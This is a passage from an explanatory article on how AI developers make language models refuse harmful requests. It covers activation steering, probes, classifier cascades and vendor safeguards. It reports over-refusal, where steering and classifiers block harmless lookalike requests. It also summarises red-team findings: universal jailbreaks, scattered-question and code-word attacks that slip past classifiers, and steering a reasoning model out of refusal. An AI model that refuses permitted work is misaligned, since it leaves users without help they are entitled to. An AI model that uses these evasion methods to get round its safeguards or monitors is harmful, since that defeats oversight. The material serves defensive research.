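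Making the vector stronger doesn't help when the gate prevents it from being applied. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports this problem in tests of CAST on toxic text. With a strict gate, CAST didn't steer most cases, so raising the strength barely reduced toxicity. The alternative is to adjust the strength continuously.

The AdaSteer method of Zhao and colleagues does this with two pushes:

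h′ = h + λᵣ · v(refuse) + λ꜀ · v(comply)

The strengths λᵣ and λ꜀ depend on the request. To set λᵣ, Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests that a model answered and measured how strong a push each one needed before the model refused. The further a request lay from refusal, the stronger the push it needed, and the relationship was nearly a straight line:

λᵣ = w × (position along the refusal direction) + b

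Fitting that line gives the numbers w and b, which the software then uses to calculate a strength for any new request from its position.

This rule would be bad for harmless requests, because they can also be far from refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, everyday instructions had an average position of −51, on a scale where zero is the average position of harmful requests that the model answers. One kind of automated attack averaged −26, so the rule would push everyday instructions at least as hard as it pushes those attacks.

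The push towards complying is meant to cancel this. Its strength depends on a second position, measured along the difference between harmless and harmful requests that the model answers. Since the model answers both groups, this position reflects harm more than refusal. Everyday instructions and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones averaged between +6 and +18, while seven kinds of attack averaged between −13 and −26. This push moved the harmless requests strongly back towards an answer and barely affected most of the attacks.

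AdaSteer raised resistance to jailbreaks from 41.4% to 91.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.3% to 85.9% on Gemma-2-9B. With AdaSteer, Qwen answered 91.1% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 95.0%, while Gemma answered 92.8%, up from 86.3%.

When Zhao and colleagues removed the compliance vector, which pushes the model towards answering, Llama 3.1 8B resisted about as many attacks as before but answered only 74.4% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 97.8%. When they replaced that vector with the reversed refusal vector, the model answered 95.2%. The compliance vector lies along the refusal direction by construction, so most of the benefit seems to come from measuring harm separately and using the result to set the steering strength.

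Fitting AdaSteer requires a small set of known jailbreaks, which Zhao and colleagues kept separate from the test attacks. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, and they caution that the method might not work as well on much larger models.

### Leaving harmless activations unchanged

Sheng and colleagues dispensed with both the gate and the fixed vector. In AlphaSteer, the software computes what to add from the activation itself:

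h′ = h + λΔh

Here Δ is a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another, and λ sets the overall strength. Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be close to zero for harmless requests and close to r for harmful ones.

Suppose each activation has a third number that is always 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, and Δ multiplies r by that number. The homeowner's question at (1, 2, 0) stays where it is. A jailbreak at (1, 2, 1) moves to (4, 2, 1), and the model refuses. A method that used only the first two numbers would treat both requests the same way, because both start with 1 and 2.

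In mathematics, the directions in which a set of activations has no component make up its *null space*. The third number in the example is in the null space of the harmless requests. For a real model, the method has three steps:

1. Collect activations from many harmless requests and find the directions in which they have almost no component.
2. Restrict Δ so that it responds only to those directions.
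3. Within that restriction, fit Δ so that it turns activations from harmful requests into r as nearly as possible, with a penalty for large values in Δ.

Harmless activations are rarely exactly zero in any direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat a set share of the weakest directions as if they were zero. This makes the protection for harmless requests approximate. The protection also depends on the harmless examples used to fit Δ, so an unusual harmless request could still get pushed towards refusal.

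They compared the method with CAST and with adding the refusal vector to every request. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Set-up | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe XSTest prompts answered | School mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
| Refusal vector on every request | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| CAST | 73.0% | 76.4% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% |

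The refusal vector stops almost every attack but makes the model useless. AlphaSteer's success rate against attacks is about one percentage point lower, but it keeps nearly all of the model's usefulness.

An older method, Surgical, tries to improve the vector instead. It subtracts the part linked to false refusals and adds the rest to the model's activations on every request. Sheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B with Surgical resisted 82.8% of jailbreaks, but the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered fell from 92.4% to 62.0%. With AlphaSteer, the model answered 91.2% of them.

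### Switching on a different way of refusing

A model with refusal training already refuses many harmful requests by itself, and steering those can only add side effects. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, designed a system called SafeSwitch to act only when the model seems about to give a harmful answer. It uses two probes:

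P(harmful answer) = P(request is harmful) × P(model complies)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probes give a blunt request from the burglar a 0.95 chance of being harmful and a 0.1 chance of getting an answer. The product is about 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the system does nothing and the model refuses unaided. If a disguised version has a 0.9 chance of being harmful and a 0.8 chance of getting an answer, the product is 0.72, so the system intervenes.

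SafeSwitch switches on extra weights, rather than a steering vector, at the model's final step, which computes the token probabilities. Han and colleagues call these weights a *refusal head* and trained it on refusals that GPT-4 wrote with explanations. The head nudges the model toward refusing by making refusing words more likely, but the model still writes the reply.

The switch matters because the refusal head is indiscriminate. These are the percentages of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered, using harmful requests from a collection called SORRY-Bench and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones:

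| Set-up | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| Refusal head always on | 2.3% | 36.5% |
| SafeSwitch | 6.6% | 62.5% |

The switch restores most of the lost answers to harmless requests and lets through only a few more harmful ones. But the results for harmful requests may overstate how well the method works, because some of the refusal head's training examples came from SORRY-Bench. When Han and colleagues trained the head only on a different collection, Llama answered 29.6% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests.

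The probes tended to miss harmful requests hidden among harmless ones. They also gave false alarms on questions about historical events, crime-related games and films, and sensitive words in ordinary situations. The homeowner's question about burglars might well be in that last group.

SafeSwitch also changed how the models refused. Among Llama's refusals, the share that explained the reason and made a helpful suggestion rose from 33.4% to 70.0%. *ALTSTEER*, the gated method from 2026, goes further by steering responses to flagged requests towards a constructive alternative instead of a bare refusal. Someone who asked how to get into a neighbour's house might get advice on settling a dispute with the neighbour. Wrongly flagging a request could also do less harm, since the homeowner might still get advice on better locks.

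### Steering a single feature

A refusal vector changes many numbers at once, and some of them may have little to do with refusal. *Sparse autoencoders* offer a possible way to be more precise. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed list of numbers called a *feature*, and each a measures how active that feature is. Most a values are zero for any given token. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable subject or behaviour by looking at the text that activates it. To steer with a feature, the software *clamps* it, which means it holds the feature's a at a high value whatever the text, and then converts the sum back into an activation.

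O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Their sparse autoencoder had 24,576 features, of which 32 were active at a time. They gave the model one plainly harmful request and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped these features to see which made the model refuse more often, and chose the most reliable.

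They compared two clamp values with an ordinary safety prompt. The exam in the last column is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning where guessing would score about 25%.

| Set-up | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% |
| Safety prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% |
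| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% |

Clamping the feature worked much better than the prompt on single requests, but it caused many more false refusals and did worse against attacks spread over several turns. It also damaged the model's general ability. The model got more exam questions wrong in every subject group and chose option C unusually often. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers, so false refusals can't explain the lower scores.

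The damage doesn't seem specific to refusal either. When they clamped a feature for Western philosophy, scores could fall even further, and the model wrote that the computer scientist Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. When they repeated the refusal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, and the exam score fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

O'Brien and colleagues could not explain why this happens. Their dictionary was fairly small, so a single feature may have covered more than refusal, and a larger dictionary might split it into separate features. They also suggest clamping the feature only when a classifier flags the request. This would leave answers to most exam questions unchanged, but the method would again depend on a classifier to screen requests.

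### Eleven kinds of refusal, one trade-off

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm, such as lacking the information to answer or the ability to do what the user wants. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal. Six concerned safety or policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. The others included incomplete questions, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless prompts that models refuse by mistake.

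The directions were clearly different. On Gemma-2-9B, two of them typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more like one another than like those for refusals of incomplete questions.

If these directions controlled separate behaviours, a developer could steer along the one for crime without making the model refuse the homeowner. Joad and colleagues tested this with 200 prompts, half of them harmful or otherwise unsuitable and half harmless, chosen so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. Steering Gemma along any of the eleven directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. Even the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it refuse 100% of the unsuitable prompts and 97% of the harmless ones.

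At that strength Gemma refuses nearly everything, so those figures can't show whether one direction is more selective than another. But when Joad and colleagues used weaker steering, false refusals still rose alongside correct ones in much the same way for every direction. Results on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B were broadly similar, although the direction for incomplete questions had almost no effect on Qwen.

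The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. Steering along the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the direction for treating the model as a person led it to stress that it wasn't human. The safety directions produced moral judgements or warnings about harm and illegality.

Joad and colleagues found a possible explanation using sparse autoencoders. A core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, while other features were specific to a subject or style. When they rebuilt each direction from the features most associated with that kind of refusal, the result closely matched the original, with average similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. The eleven directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of partly shared features, and pushing along any of them also activates the shared core.

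This helps explain why Surgical, which refines the vector but applies it to every request, still caused many false refusals on Llama. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer do better because they vary how far they move each request's activations. But the study covered only three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and different kinds of refusal might be further apart in larger models.

### Models that reason before they answer

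Most of the models in these experiments answer immediately, but many current models first write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning that becomes part of the context for the answer. Steering may therefore have to counteract the influence of this reasoning.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. They steered it away from refusal, the opposite of what a developer would normally want, on 100 harmful instructions that it otherwise refused. They then varied what happened to the reasoning:

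| Reasoning | Steering during the answer | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 39–43% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

The range in the first row comes from measuring the direction at two points, after the user's message and after the reasoning. In both cases, the original chain of thought helped the model keep refusing despite the steering. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, almost all of its refusals disappeared. The new reasoning reversed nearly half of the refusals even after the steering stopped, so some of the effect came from the reasoning text itself.

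The same thing may happen when a developer steers towards refusal. If a model has already reasoned its way to helping the burglar, adding a refusal vector at the start of the answer might come too late, in which case the software would also need to steer the reasoning. Yang, Meier and colleagues didn't test steering in that direction, and their evidence comes from one model. They also read only some of the reasoning, so they can't say which steps sustained the refusals.

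Reasoning models also make it harder to count elicited refusals. In 50 hand-labelled replies, searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" found only 36% of the refusals, while a Llama Guard classifier found 84%. A developer who relied on the phrases could conclude that steering had failed when the model was refusing in other words.

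## Blocking with separate classifiers

Every method of eliciting a refusal relies on the model to refuse, but a separate classifier can block the exchange itself. Its success depends on what it has learned to recognise and how much of the exchange it can read before a harmful answer reaches the user.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is the most detailed published account of how to build a separate classifier. The method starts from a *constitution*, a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should allow and block. (Anthropic also uses the word for a separate document about how Claude should behave.) The paper's example for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals.

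The constitution's list of allowed content is essential for limiting false refusals. If the constitution only forbade advice on getting into houses, the classifier would block homeowners as well as burglars. If it also allowed explanations of common burglary methods for people protecting their homes, the classifier would have examples of both allowed and forbidden requests.

The classifier learns from examples, so the researchers have to turn the list into training data:

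1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them, changing the system prompt or wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
3. The model without safety training also reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them spread over several turns.
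4. The researchers add ordinary harmless material from outside contractors.

Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model on the labelled examples. They had first tried prompting an existing model to act as a classifier, but fine-tuning made it easier to fix weaknesses one by one, and a specialised model needs less computation.

A developer can change what the classifier blocks by editing its constitution, but the edit takes effect only after the developer produces new training data, retrains the classifier and tests it. In August 2026, Anthropic finished several weeks of this work on Claude Fable 5's biology classifier. Rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retraining the classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

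### A score at every token

The 2025 system used two classifiers. One checked the request before the main model began its reply. The other estimated, after each token of the reply, whether the finished reply would be harmful. The system could therefore show the user the reply as the model wrote it and stop it at any point.

To train the reply classifier, Sharma and colleagues gave every token the label of the whole reply and minimised

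L = λ × L(next token) + sum over all tokens of L(harm)

L(harm) measures how far the estimate at a token is from the correct label. L(next token) is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets the weight of this penalty, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling. Using the highest value so far as the estimate at each token gave better results than using the latest value. This matches how the classifier works in use, where one high score ends the reply and later low scores can't restore it.

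The paper reports a long human test and a modest running cost, but for different versions of the system. The human test used a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a subject, and offered up to $15,000. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did, too many for ordinary use.

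The later version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and a constitution about chemical weapons. In automated tests on jailbreak attempts that the classifiers had not seen in training, the system refused over 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming tested the earlier version, so they are only indirect evidence about this more practical one.

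One participant in the human test seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The cause turned out to be a software error that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the reply.

### Reading the request, the answer or both

A classifier that reads only the request can miss a harmful question if an attacker scatters its parts through a long, harmless text and leaves the model to put them together. A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harm written in code words, because the answer may look harmless without the request that set up the code.

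Sharma and colleagues anticipated some of this and trained the request classifier to block attempts to establish a code. Cunningham and colleagues still found attacks of both kinds that got past the two classifiers.

These disguises make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. The difference between the two is a bad sign for defenders, since an attacker might find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

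For undisguised requests, a classifier may work about as well reading the request as reading the reply. In tests by Chawla and colleagues, Llama Guard caught the same share of harmful requests either way.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the request classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. A question scattered in pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it, and code words are easier to spot next to the instructions that introduced them. The existing request classifier also worked well on whole exchanges, so they didn't need to train a new kind. They dropped the separate answer classifier to keep the system simple. Since a larger model now had to read every answer, the safeguard used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

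To compare the designs, the researchers again paid people to attack them, this time with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier.

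That halves the rate, but at the old rate they would have found only about four in 226,000 attempts, so finding two could easily be luck. The exchange classifier may also take longer to break. Four attacks on the older system worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The two systems guarded different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

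### Screening cheaply first

Most traffic is plainly harmless, so running a compute-heavy classifier on all of it is wasteful. In a *cascade*, a lighter classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. A flag from the first classifier only leads to another check, so the developer can make that classifier very sensitive without annoying many users.

In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the cheap classifier was about a third of the size of the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

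1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first classifier in the cascade accounts for about 77% of the system's compute because it runs on everything. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from a newer version of the second classifier, which used a third as much compute even without the cascade.

In a cascade, a classifier that uses less compute runs first, and the better classifier checks only what the first one flags, so it can't catch attacks that the first one misses. To limit such misses, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection.

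Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. Nobody in the paid programme got all eight questions answered, but expert attackers outside it did, with a lot of work and automated tools.

### A probe as the first check

With most of the money going to the cheap classifier, the obvious next step was to replace it with a probe, which costs almost nothing. The probe's estimate that an exchange is harmful, after each token, is

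p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is one list of the token's activations from every layer, W is an equally long list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The sum in brackets is the token's raw score, z, and σ turns it into a probability.

Raw scores jump around from word to word, so during training Cunningham and colleagues average them over the last 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] ÷ 16

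Suppose the homeowner's exchange scores −4 on most tokens but 20 on the word "burglar". That word alone would trigger a flag if scores weren't averaged, but the average over 16 tokens is (20 − 15 × 4) ÷ 16 = −2.5, which counts as harmless. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 3 could trigger a flag, because their average is 3.

When the probe is running, a moving average does the same job more cheaply:

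new average = a × new score + (1 − a) × old average

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores fade. The software needs to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

Training the probe is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge the exchange partway through. Suppose the burglar's and the homeowner's exchanges open with the same paragraph about how door locks work, and only the burglar's goes on to something harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards "harmful" on that paragraph in one exchange and "harmless" in the other. The probe would settle on a 50% probability of harm, even though the paragraph is harmless in both.

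Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting the error at each token:

w(t) = e^z̄(t) ÷ (sum of e^z̄ over all tokens in the exchange)

A token with an average score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4, because e⁷ is about 1,100. The probe can therefore score the paragraph about locks as harmless with almost no penalty, even in the burglar's exchange. A confident false alarm anywhere in the homeowner's exchange gets a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because a single flag would stop the reply.

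A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe beat the cascade's low-compute classifier and almost matched its high-compute one, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The true success rate may be higher, because an attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared.

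Averaging the probe's score with that of the more compute-intensive classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two classifiers that read text. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mix using the same data they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result, but a plain average did nearly as well. The main model's activations seem to carry information about harm that another model doesn't get from the text. Zhang and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their probe caught nearly every attack on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse.

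### The full system

The final design, which Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, puts a probe in front of a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. When the probe passes an exchange on, the score that decides is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe passed on about 5.5% of real traffic. These are the results for the four designs:

| Design | Computation, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic flagged |
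|---|---|---|---|
| Request classifier and answer classifier | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive classifier | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the pair of classifiers. The 40-fold figure makes the system look better because its baseline, the exchange classifier, needed the most computation of any design.

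Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. The improvement looks much smaller in their table, where the older design flagged 0.073% of traffic. Two of the intermediate designs flagged less traffic than the final one.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. One vulnerability is very little to base a rate on, and they would have found only about two at the exchange classifier's rate and about four at the oldest system's. The evidence that the final system saves computation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it resists attacks better. All these tests also concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the line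 between harmful and harmless is clearer than in, for example, computer security.

### Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguard

Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users. The two products differ in their safeguards, and the cybersecurity safeguards follow the design for Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's June system card, a probe screens all traffic and a language-model classifier reviews what the probe flags.

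To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules on cybersecurity and varied them to resemble the jailbreaks it worries about most. It then added attacks written by automated systems. It gave extra weight to tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself, because it sees these as the main route to widespread abuse.

Long tasks are another reason the probe has to keep running throughout the conversation. In ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards. A check on the opening request alone would probably have missed some of these attempts.

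In a later post, Anthropic sets out four categories of request and what the classifiers should do with them:

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large share |
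| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, studying logs after an attack | Allow |

*Dual use* means that both attackers and defenders can benefit. The large share of blocks in the low-risk category comes from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic sets the threshold so that a request must look very clearly safe to get through, which also blocks some benign work. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

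Anthropic treats finding a software flaw as low-risk if other widely available models could find it, and as high-risk otherwise. The same request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model, and Anthropic then has to update the classifier.

The rules have already changed once. According to Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1, the model is now allowed to look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that its developers write. Searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run, are still blocked because attackers often don't have the source code.

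The September card also describes the probe as passing anything related to cybersecurity to the larger classifier, where the June card described it as passing on only suspicious traffic. If the new wording reflects a design change, the probe now has a simpler job and leaves more of the judgement to the larger classifier.

### Other developers' classifiers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar combination. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have new classifiers that read activations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Other systems scan some conversations and block unsafe output in real time, or look for patterns across several conversations.

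The security company NeuralTrust adds in its summary of the card that a flag from the activation classifier first pauses the reply. A separate check then decides whether to block it or let it continue. The pause delays the reply but prevents further harmful text from reaching the user while the second check runs.

NeuralTrust also describes a cascade that covers every conversation. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a "safety reasoner" examines those more closely. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first check looks for a topic, while their own looks for jailbreak attempts. The probe in Anthropic's September card seems closer to OpenAI's approach.

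A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, and an attacker has to hide the whole subject to avoid the second check. The drawback is that every student's question about cell biology also goes to the second classifier, which uses more compute.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for things the user never authorised, so it guards against misbehaviour by the model as well as misuse by people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the monitor covers all use outside the company in which the model has tools, and that it requires significant computation.

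Developers without such resources can download a ready-made classifier, such as Llama Guard. It reads only text, so they can put it in front of any model, including one they reach through another company's interface. A probe needs the main model's activations, which outside customers of a closed model usually can't get, and each model needs its own trained probe.

Separate classifiers are convenient, but they can also refuse harmless requests. In tests by Chawla and colleagues, Llama Guard refused more than a third of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Fable 5's broad classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data, but that was on ordinary traffic, which is a much easier test.

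### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a classifier's flag is to withhold the answer. If the flag comes partway through a reply, the reply stops there and the user keeps the text that has already appeared.

Fallback is automatic in the Claude apps. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's interface can turn it on or write their own software to retry the request. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, users choose whether to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. OpenAI introduced this option because Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and they would also block some benign users.

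The safety of fallback depends on the model that takes over. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers consistently send those tasks to Opus 4.8. The company sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5, but Fable 5.1 still uses Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity on most interfaces, probably because Opus 5 is better at cyberattacks. In a test of writing attacks on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 produced a working one in 8.8% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%.

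Stopping a long task can also waste hours of legitimate work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the new monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. In other settings, such as the developer interface, the task stops.

Some people need the answers that a classifier blocks. A security tester and a criminal can send the same request, and the classifier cannot determine from the text which of them is authorised to break into the system. The homeowner has the same problem if a burglar asks an identical question. Developers can only settle such cases with information from outside the conversation, so they vet users and relax the safeguards for those who pass.

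Anthropic lifts safeguards for selected users by subject. At Fable 5's launch, it planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. By September, it had separate verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. It also offers Claude Security, which uses the stronger Mythos 5.1 model to scan a business customer's code for flaws and suggest fixes. The customer can't use the model for anything else through this service.

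The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals, involves identity checks, account security, monitoring and limits on approved uses. Vetting moves part of the risk from the classifier to the account, because someone who steals a vetted user's login may also get the looser safeguards.

Some attacks can't be detected from a single exchange because they spread the work over many. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find these attacks and to identify false alarms. It says it won't train new models on the data.

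OpenAI blocks some requests based on what it learns about an account, but it also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of risky cyber requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. Astra writes these refusals itself, so this method elicits the model's own refusal instead of blocking the request.

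## Whether an elicited refusal is a stable disposition or a shallow trigger

An elicited refusal can read exactly like one the model would have written by itself, but the two may not be equally dependable. The nudge may bring out a *disposition*, a tendency to refuse that responds to the harm itself and holds across wordings and settings. The developer can then expect the model to refuse harmful requests that nobody tested. Or the nudge may be a *shallow trigger*, a surface cue that causes refusal whether or not the request is harmful. In that case, the developer can rely on refusals only where the cue works, and the model will also refuse harmless requests that contain it.

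### Three locksmiths and five tests

Suppose a burglar asks three locksmiths to open his neighbour's house. The first promised years ago never to open a house for someone who doesn't live there, and she says no when a colleague reminds her of the promise. The second says no because someone has slipped him a drug that makes him say no to every question. The third agrees to help but can't, because someone has locked him in his workshop.

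The burglar gets no help from any of them, so this one request can't tell the three apart. Five tests might:

1. Does the refusal survive rewording and translation?
2. Does it persist deep into the reply, even after the reply has begun to help?
3. Does it spare harmless requests that resemble harmful ones?
4. Does it last over many turns of conversation?
5. Does it outlive the nudge?

A model made to refuse by an outside intervention, such as activation steering, can keep refusing a harmful request however it is reworded and late into a conversation. Its refusals look shallow only when it also refuses harmless requests that resemble the harmful one, or when the intervention is removed and it stops refusing. A high refusal rate on reworded requests is therefore weak evidence of a disposition unless the model still answers the harmless lookalikes.

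The locked door corresponds to a block. The locksmith behind it never refused, and he will go with the burglar once someone opens it.

Whether a refusal outlasts the nudge is harder to test fairly. By definition, the model would have answered the request without the nudge, so it will answer if the developer removes the nudge and starts a new conversation. The reminded locksmith might fail that test too, since she could have forgotten her promise. A fairer test removes the nudge partway through a reply or a conversation and checks whether the model keeps refusing.

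Philosophers have used similar cases to work out what a disposition is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the simplest account is that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. But a styrofoam dish, which isn't fragile, would also break when struck if someone nearby hated the sound enough to tear the dish apart. That person is a *mimicker* of fragility, much as the drug mimics a principled refusal. Packing material *masks* a glass's fragility by keeping it from breaking, as the locked door masks the locksmith's willingness to help.

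A *fink* changes the object at the moment of the test. For example, a device might sense that something is about to touch a dead electrical wire and make the wire live just in time. Gated steering works similarly, because the software adds the refusal vector only when it detects a harmful request. Some philosophers, including Choi and Gundersen, say that the wire with the device attached is live. David Lewis held that a disposition depends only on what the object itself is like. This implies that the wire is dead, because an identical wire without the device is dead.

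Both views are useful for a model. Someone using the finished product needs the model and its software together to refuse reliably, but someone who copies the weights or builds another product on the same model gets the model without that software. Most of the five tests can apply to the whole product, but only removing the nudge tests the model alone.

### The case that a nudge is only a switch

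The sceptical argument starts from steering:

1. Adding a refusal vector makes a model refuse harmless requests.
2. A response to harm would not do that.
3. So the refusals that the vector elicits reveal a switch.

Arditi and colleagues showed on 13 models that adding a refusal vector to every request at full strength makes models refuse harmless requests. There is much less support for assuming that other nudges do the same. The Claude app's system prompt, for example, caused few false refusals.

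The premise about harm holds only if the vector does not change what the model judges to be harmful. If the vector made a model treat yoga as dangerous, the model's refusal to discuss yoga would still be a response to perceived harm, though a mistaken one.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference between judging a request harmful and refusing it. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the marker tokens that follow it. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests lay close together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the markers, requests grouped by whether the model would refuse them, so a harmful request that it would answer lay near the harmless ones that it would answer.

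Subtracting averages at the two points gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1. Steering along either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from refusals alone that the directions do different things.

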